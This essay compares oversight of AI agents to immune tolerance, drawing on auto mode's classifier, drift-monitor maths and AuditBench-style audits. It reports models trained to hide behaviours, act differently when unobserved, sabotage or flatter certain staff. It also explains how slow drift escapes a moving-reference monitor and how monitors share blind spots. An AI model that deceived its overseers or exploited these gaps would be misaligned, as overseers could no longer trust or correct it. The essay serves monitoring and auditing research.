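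Monitors tend to flag the same unusual but harmless sessions. If B flags a third of the normal sessions that A flags, requiring both to flag a session removes only two thirds of A's false alarms. The combined rate is then about 0.1%, and a million sessions again produce about 1,000 false alarms.

Detection falls too, as with Google's two-step service, because drift now has to trigger both monitors.

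The two stages of auto mode use the same model and the same record of the session, and differ only in their final instruction, so they are not independent. The second stage is useful because it examines the evidence more carefully, but it has no new evidence. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

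Anthropic removes one source of shared error by giving the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier that a dangerous command is safe.

Monitors can also share blind spots with the model they watch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that monitors detect harmful requests more often when the model refuses them than when it answers them. Multiplying the model's miss rate by the monitor's would therefore underestimate how often both miss a harmful request.

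A good second signal uses a different kind of evidence from the first. Kim, Bentley and colleagues, in *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection - A Review*, describe an early IBM virus detector that exposed decoy programs to a suspected virus. If a decoy became infected, the suspected program was almost certainly a virus, however ordinary its code looked. They also describe ADENOIDS, a system whose anomaly detector starts only after another component has found clear evidence of an attack, such as a broken security rule. This reduces false alarms, but the anomaly detector cannot give the first warning.

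An agent monitor could use a similar test. If an agent proposes to delete a folder, the monitor could delete a copy of it in a test environment and check whether any program stops working. The result would not depend on how unusual the action looked.

Cunningham and colleagues also combine different kinds of evidence. Their monitor merges a score based on the model's activations with a score from a separate classifier that reads the text, so a strong warning from one can make up for a weak one from the other. The two together were more robust than either alone.

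### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm does the most direct harm when it triggers an automatic response. Hofmeyr and Forrest considered letting LISYS cut off suspicious computers but warned that a wrong response could deny service to legitimate users, which they compared to autoimmunity.

Auto mode limits the harm from false alarms by blocking the action without ending the session. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system hands control to the user, or ends the session if nobody is available. A wrong block therefore usually means one retry, though several in a row can stop legitimate work left running overnight.

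People also learn to ignore frequent alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power stations and factories suggested that operators would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. Anthropic has since measured something similar in Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one such request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

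Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the drop during sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

The experiment also shows that a tired person can be a poor second signal. The testers rejected 143 commands, and auto mode blocked all but 6 of them. If auto mode's misses had been independent of the testers', it would have missed about 16 of the 143. A rule modeled on co-stimulation, which blocks a command only when both object, would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13%.

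LISYS treats an operator's failure to respond as evidence that the alarm was false, so an operator who stopped reading alarms would also cause it to delete its most useful detectors. Suspending an unconfirmed detector would be safer than deleting it, because a person could restore it later.

False alarms could do their most lasting harm in training. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever the drift monitor from the example of a million sessions raises an alarm. About 99 in 100 penalties would fall on acceptable behaviour, and the model might learn to avoid unfamiliar assignments or unusual tools even when they are the right choice. Because training changes the model's weights, the harm would affect every later session, whereas a blocked action affects only one. This is closer to type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys cells that the body cannot easily replace. Having a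 person check the alarms before they are used in training would prevent most of this harm, and 1,000 alarms are few enough to check.

### Too much tolerance

The controls that prevent autoimmunity can also make the body more vulnerable to other diseases. Many tumours survive partly by activating these controls, which restrain T cells. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block some of the controls, which helps the immune system attack the tumour but often causes inflammation in healthy organs such as the gut and skin.

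Monitors have the same trade-off. The second stage of auto mode removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that got through. In LISYS, a longer tolerisation period reduces false alarms but also gives an intruder's activity more time to be learned as self. A higher activation threshold lets through an attacker who makes few connections or spreads them out.

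People also create tolerance themselves by loosening or disabling a monitor that interrupts them too often, which leaves them less protected than a more lenient monitor that they would have kept. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without permission, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

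The acceptable number of false alarms depends partly on what happens after an alarm. Glickman and colleagues point out that a high false positive rate is tolerable when another process reviews every alarm. When many detectors act on their own, their false alarms add up.

In the example of a million sessions, spending 15 minutes reviewing each of the 1,010 alarms would take about 250 hours, or 25 hours for each drifted session found. That could be worthwhile if a drifted agent might destroy a customer database, but not if it might only write clumsy emails.

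A developer can therefore be stricter about some actions than others. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without the classifier's approval, because version control keeps the earlier versions. The classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

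## Drift that a self/nonself detector misses

A stricter threshold catches more drift only if the drift looks unusual, and some drift doesn't. It can be so slow that the reference shifts with it, consist almost entirely of the system's usual behaviour, or have begun before the reference was set. The immune system has similar trouble with gradual change, tumours and infections that begin before birth.

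### Slow change

Pradeu, Jaeger and Vivier (2013), in *The speed of change*, proposed the discontinuity theory, in which immune cells attack when the molecules around them change abruptly and adapt when the change is gradual or prolonged. Under this theory, timing matters more than whether a molecule is foreign.

Their main example is the natural killer cell, a white blood cell that destroys infected and cancerous cells. Healthy cells carry MHC class I molecules, and natural killer cells attack cells that have lost them, as happens in some viral infections. But natural killer cells stop attacking cells without MHC class I after researchers transfer them into an environment that has none. Macrophages, which engulf microbes and debris, adapt similarly. After exposure to a little bacterial toxin, they respond only weakly to more.

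The theory predicts a strong response to a molecule that appears suddenly. If the molecule stays, the response fades, and if it appears slowly, there is hardly any response at all. Pradeu and colleagues express this in a formula, where x is roughly the average size of recent changes in the signal:

response = 100 / (1 + e^(5 − x))

A steady signal gives x = 0 and a response of 0.7, which is close to none. A signal rising by 1 unit per time step produces a response of about 2, and one rising by 10 units per step produces about 99. A signal could therefore reach any level without producing a response much above 2, as long as it rose slowly enough.

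The evidence for the theory is better for natural killer cells and macrophages than for T cells. Autoimmune disease is hard for the theory to explain, because the attack continues for years although the body's own molecules are always present. Pradeu and colleagues suggest that these molecules may keep changing, or that immune cells may meet them only intermittently. They had not tested either idea, and the theory would be hard to refute if its defenders could always assume that some such change had gone undetected.

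*Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* (Mauffette Denis, Mochulska et al., 2025) simulates the competition between infections and T cells. The simulated immune system eliminated fast-growing infections, while slow-growing ones persisted at a low level. Growth rate alone determined the outcome unless the infection was large from the start. A slow infection could also protect a faster one that activated the same T cells. In one simulation, the faster infection persisted but would have been eliminated without the slower one. The researchers suggest that a tumour could escape the immune system by growing slowly at first and speeding up later, but this is a prediction from equations that still needs to be tested in experiments.

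A drift monitor that keeps updating its reference has the same weakness. Suppose it summarises each session as a single number, x, and compares that number with a reference, R. After each session it moves the reference a fraction a of the way towards the new number:

R ← R + a(x − R)

If the agent's behaviour drifts by v per session, the gap between behaviour and reference changes as follows:

next gap = (1 − a) × gap + v

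Each update removes a fraction a of the gap, and the next session adds v. The gap stops growing when these amounts are equal, which happens at a gap of v/a. With a = 0.1 and v = 0.05, the gap settles at 0.5, so a monitor that raises an alarm at a gap of 1 never detects the drift.

| Session | Total drift | Gap from the moving reference | Gap from a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
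| 20 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 1.0 (alarm) |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 (alarm) |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 (alarm) |

Updating the reference more slowly helps detect gradual drift. With a = 0.04, the moving reference would trigger an alarm at session 40, when the total drift is 2. But for any update rate, a slow enough drift will escape detection.

The moving reference also adjusts to sudden changes. If behaviour jumps by 2 and stays there, the monitor with a = 0.1 raises an alarm for seven sessions and then stops, even if nobody has dealt with the problem.

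A fixed reference avoids both problems but flags every legitimate update. If a company adopts a new refund policy that shifts its agent's behaviour by 1.5, the monitor will raise an alarm in every session from then on, and these alarms will hide any real drift. The company can reset the reference, but if the agent had already drifted by 0.8 before the new policy, a careless reset would make that drift part of self too.

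A sensible compromise is to keep a moving reference to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to measure the total change. Only an authorised person should be able to move the fixed reference, and only by the amount that the approved change explains. The company could estimate that amount by running a saved copy of the original agent on the same tasks under the old policy and the new one. It should also keep the original reference, because many small approved changes can add up to one that nobody would have approved at once.

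Even a monitor with only a moving reference could record how far that reference has moved. In the example, the reference has moved by 4.5 after 100 sessions, which is clear evidence of drift that the gap of 0.5 does not show.

### Change from within

Drift from retraining, imitation or an agent's own notes develops inside the system, as a tumour does in the body. In 1957, Macfarlane Burnet and Lewis Thomas proposed immune surveillance, the idea that T cells find and destroy tumours. *Cancer immunotherapy in progress* (Ikeda, 2025) describes early evidence from genetically identical mice. After researchers removed a tumour from a mouse, the mouse resisted a new transplant of the same tumour but not of others. Each tumour therefore carried distinctive molecules, which fits later evidence that T cells can recognise peptides very close to self.

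Mice born without a thymus did not develop more tumours than normal mice when exposed to a carcinogen, which seemed to contradict the theory. But Kumar and Stewart (2026), in *25 Years of Cancer Immunoediting*, explain that these mice still have some working T cells, as well as natural killer cells and macrophages. Robert Schreiber's group later found that mice without the RAG2 gene, which have no mature T or B cells, developed tumours earlier and more often than normal mice after exposure to a carcinogen.

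Schreiber's group then transplanted the tumours into new mice. All the tumours from normal mice grew in other normal mice, but normal mice rejected 40% of the tumours from immune-deficient mice. The immune systems of the original normal mice had apparently destroyed the tumours that were easiest to recognise and left the others. The group called this immunoediting.

Retraining a model whenever a drift monitor raises an alarm could likewise leave only the drift that the monitor misses. Researchers usually create drift or backdoors for their tests without a monitor in place, so their test cases resemble the tumours from immune-deficient mice. A detector that performs well on these cases may do much worse on drift that has already survived monitoring.

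Evidence from people suggests that immune surveillance works against some cancers but not others. Kidney transplant recipients take drugs that suppress the immune system, and *Cancer risks in people on dialysis and kidney transplant recipients* reports that their cancer risk in Catalonia was nearly four times that of the general population. Immune suppression cannot explain the whole increase, because people on dialysis had more than twice the normal risk. Some of the largest increases were in cancers that viruses cause, where the immune system may control the virus more than the tumour. *Non-immunological complications following kidney transplantation* finds no increase in breast or prostate cancer.

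Tumours come to be tolerated in several ways:

- **They become part of self.** In mice with a type of myeloma, a protein from the tumour travelled through the blood to the thymus. According to *How Do CD4+ T Cells Detect and Eliminate Tumor Cells*, the thymus then deleted developing T cells that recognised it.
- **They start small.** McBride and Howie (1986), in *Induction of tolerance to a murine fibrosarcoma in two zones of dosage*, injected mice with different numbers of tumour cells. Between 10,000 and a million cells provoked immunity. Between 10 and 1,000 cells produced tolerance instead, and those mice could no longer respond to a larger dose that would normally have provoked immunity.
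- **They cause no alarm.** Without infection or tissue damage, T cells get no co-stimulation, and *Revisiting T Cell Tolerance as a Checkpoint Target for Cancer Immunotherapy* describes tolerance as the default result.
- **They change.** Some tumour cells stop displaying the molecules that T cells recognise, or produce molecules that restrain T cells.

Unnoticed drift can enter a monitor's self set much as the myeloma protein entered the thymus. Requiring a person to check a sample of sessions before any are added to the set would reduce this risk.

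Making a monitor more sensitive does not help when its measurements are the same before and after the drift. Checkpoint inhibitors, which release the restraints on T cells, have a similar limit, and according to Ikeda they help only 10% to 30% of patients in most types of cancer. A better remedy is to add evidence that the agent's usual behaviour cannot supply, such as emissions records in the simulated investment fund. The developer should also keep at least one monitor out of training, in line with Reis and La Cava's principle of strategic diversity.

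### A bad starting point

The immune system can also accept something harmful because it was present while tolerance formed. A calf that catches bovine viral diarrhoea virus early enough in the womb can carry it for life, because its immune system treats the virus as part of the body.

An experiment that Pradeu and colleagues cite shows how much macrophages' responses depend on what was normal in the animal they came from. Cells throughout the body carry a protein called CD47, which stops macrophages from engulfing them. Macrophages from normal mice engulf red blood cells that lack CD47, but macrophages from mice that never had CD47 leave the same cells alone.

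The 1994 algorithm needed clean data for the same reason. A monitor fitted to a model that is already misaligned can even work against a later repair, because the repaired behaviour will be unlike anything in the self set and will raise an alarm.

Further monitoring against that reference will not reveal the problem, so somebody has to investigate the model itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well such investigations work. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked.

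The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that made the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
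| Chat, plus a tool that made the target write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort investigating them. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. Stronger auditors would probably do better, but the task was easier than a real audit in some ways. The auditor knew there was something to find, it had ten guesses, and each behaviour came from narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than misalignment that arises on its own.

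One hidden behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat alone, and no tool that examined activations helped. When the auditor could make the target model write users' messages, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. The targets wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the auditor to compare how the models treated staff from different AI companies.

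A self/nonself detector built from such a model's records would have found nothing wrong, because uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers had been normal from the beginning. The successful audits needed a way to find situations the auditor had not thought of, and a comparison between users who should have been treated the same. They also relied on a judgement that feedback should not depend on where somebody works, which no record of the model's behaviour could supply.

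Comparison with a clean model can also help. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from clean ones. They then trained both groups on open examples of the bad behaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters. In every pair, the model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more strongly than the clean one.

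A further test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. Training 10% or fewer of the adjustable weights was enough to bring this behaviour out. At 5%, the model showed it 64% as strongly as after full training, but showed no sign of two unrelated behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour to use this method, but has to name the behaviour first and have another model or behaviour to compare it with.

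An audit can also give too much reassurance. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Anthropic uses its existing models to help develop new ones, so a problem that an audit misses could affect the next model or the monitors that watch it. Auditing each new model against written standards as well as its predecessor would make this less likely.

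### Is there an immune self?

Some philosophers doubt that the immune system has a self to protect. Alfred Tauber, a philosopher and historian of immunology, has argued that the immune self is a metaphor and has no fixed boundary in the body. In *Immunology and individuality*, the philosopher Thomas Pradeu presents his discontinuity theory as an alternative to the self/nonself framework and danger theory. The original paper on discontinuity theory had offered it as a way to unify the older theories. In later work, Eberl and Pradeu describe the trigger for an immune response as a change in what is normal.

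The main difficulty for the self/nonself model is the exceptions that also prompted danger theory, such as tumours and gut bacteria. Defining self as whatever the immune system tolerates would remove these exceptions, but it would also make the claim that the immune system tolerates self true by definition, so the claim would explain nothing.

Mechanisms such as deletion in the thymus are still real, but this criticism undermines the idea that they rely on a fixed definition of the body.

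A developer makes the same circular argument by defining a model's intended dispositions as whatever its records contain. On that definition, the model could not have been misaligned when recording began. But an intended disposition is a standard, and recorded behavior can violate it. If a developer wants honest feedback and a thousand recorded sessions contain flattery, the model failed to meet the standard in all of them.

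The records also don't show which norm the developer intended. Suppose every Anthropic researcher in the self set happened to submit good work. The model's praise would then fit "praise good work" and "praise Anthropic researchers" equally well. The two rules differ only when one of those researchers submits bad work, and the records contain no such case.

We can judge an immune system by whether it protects the body, regardless of what it tolerates. If it leaves a fatal tumour alone, it has failed, whether or not immunologists classify the tumour as self. For an AI system, people have to supply the standard by writing down what they want, deciding who may change that description and checking the records against it. The description will be incomplete, but they can correct it when a new case shows what is missing.

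### Detecting change without knowing the right goal

A change detector can still be useful to people who disagree about the right goal or cannot state it fully, because they only need to agree that they want to know when a system's behaviour changes. For example, someone who notices that an agent has started deleting project reports can ask whether it should, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about reports.

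Ordinary tests are poor at finding such surprises. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations measure only the abilities and dispositions their designers had in mind. Model diffing, which compares two models to find systematic differences, can reveal ones the designers didn't anticipate.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple method for comparing a fine-tuned model with the version it came from. The method runs both models on the same ordinary web text, finds the words or word fragments to which the fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability than the original does at each point, and counts which appear most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may assign a higher probability to "cake" even in text about something else. On models with deliberately implanted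 biases, the method found words related to more than a third of the biases without advance information about what to look for.

These words are clues, and an auditor still has to work out what they mean and whether the change is bad. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models through features of their activations, also presents its method as a first step that needs careful validation. Comparing two models leaves out whatever they share, so it cannot reveal a bad disposition that the original already had.

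A change detector is therefore most useful after a good audit. If people have examined a model and found its behaviour acceptable, they can use the detector to learn when that conclusion may no longer hold, and they can act on the warning without a complete theory of the right goal. But if the audit missed a hidden behaviour, the detector will not flag it as long as the behaviour stays the same. In the AuditBench experiments, the auditor failed to identify the hidden behaviour 42% of the time, even with the best tool.
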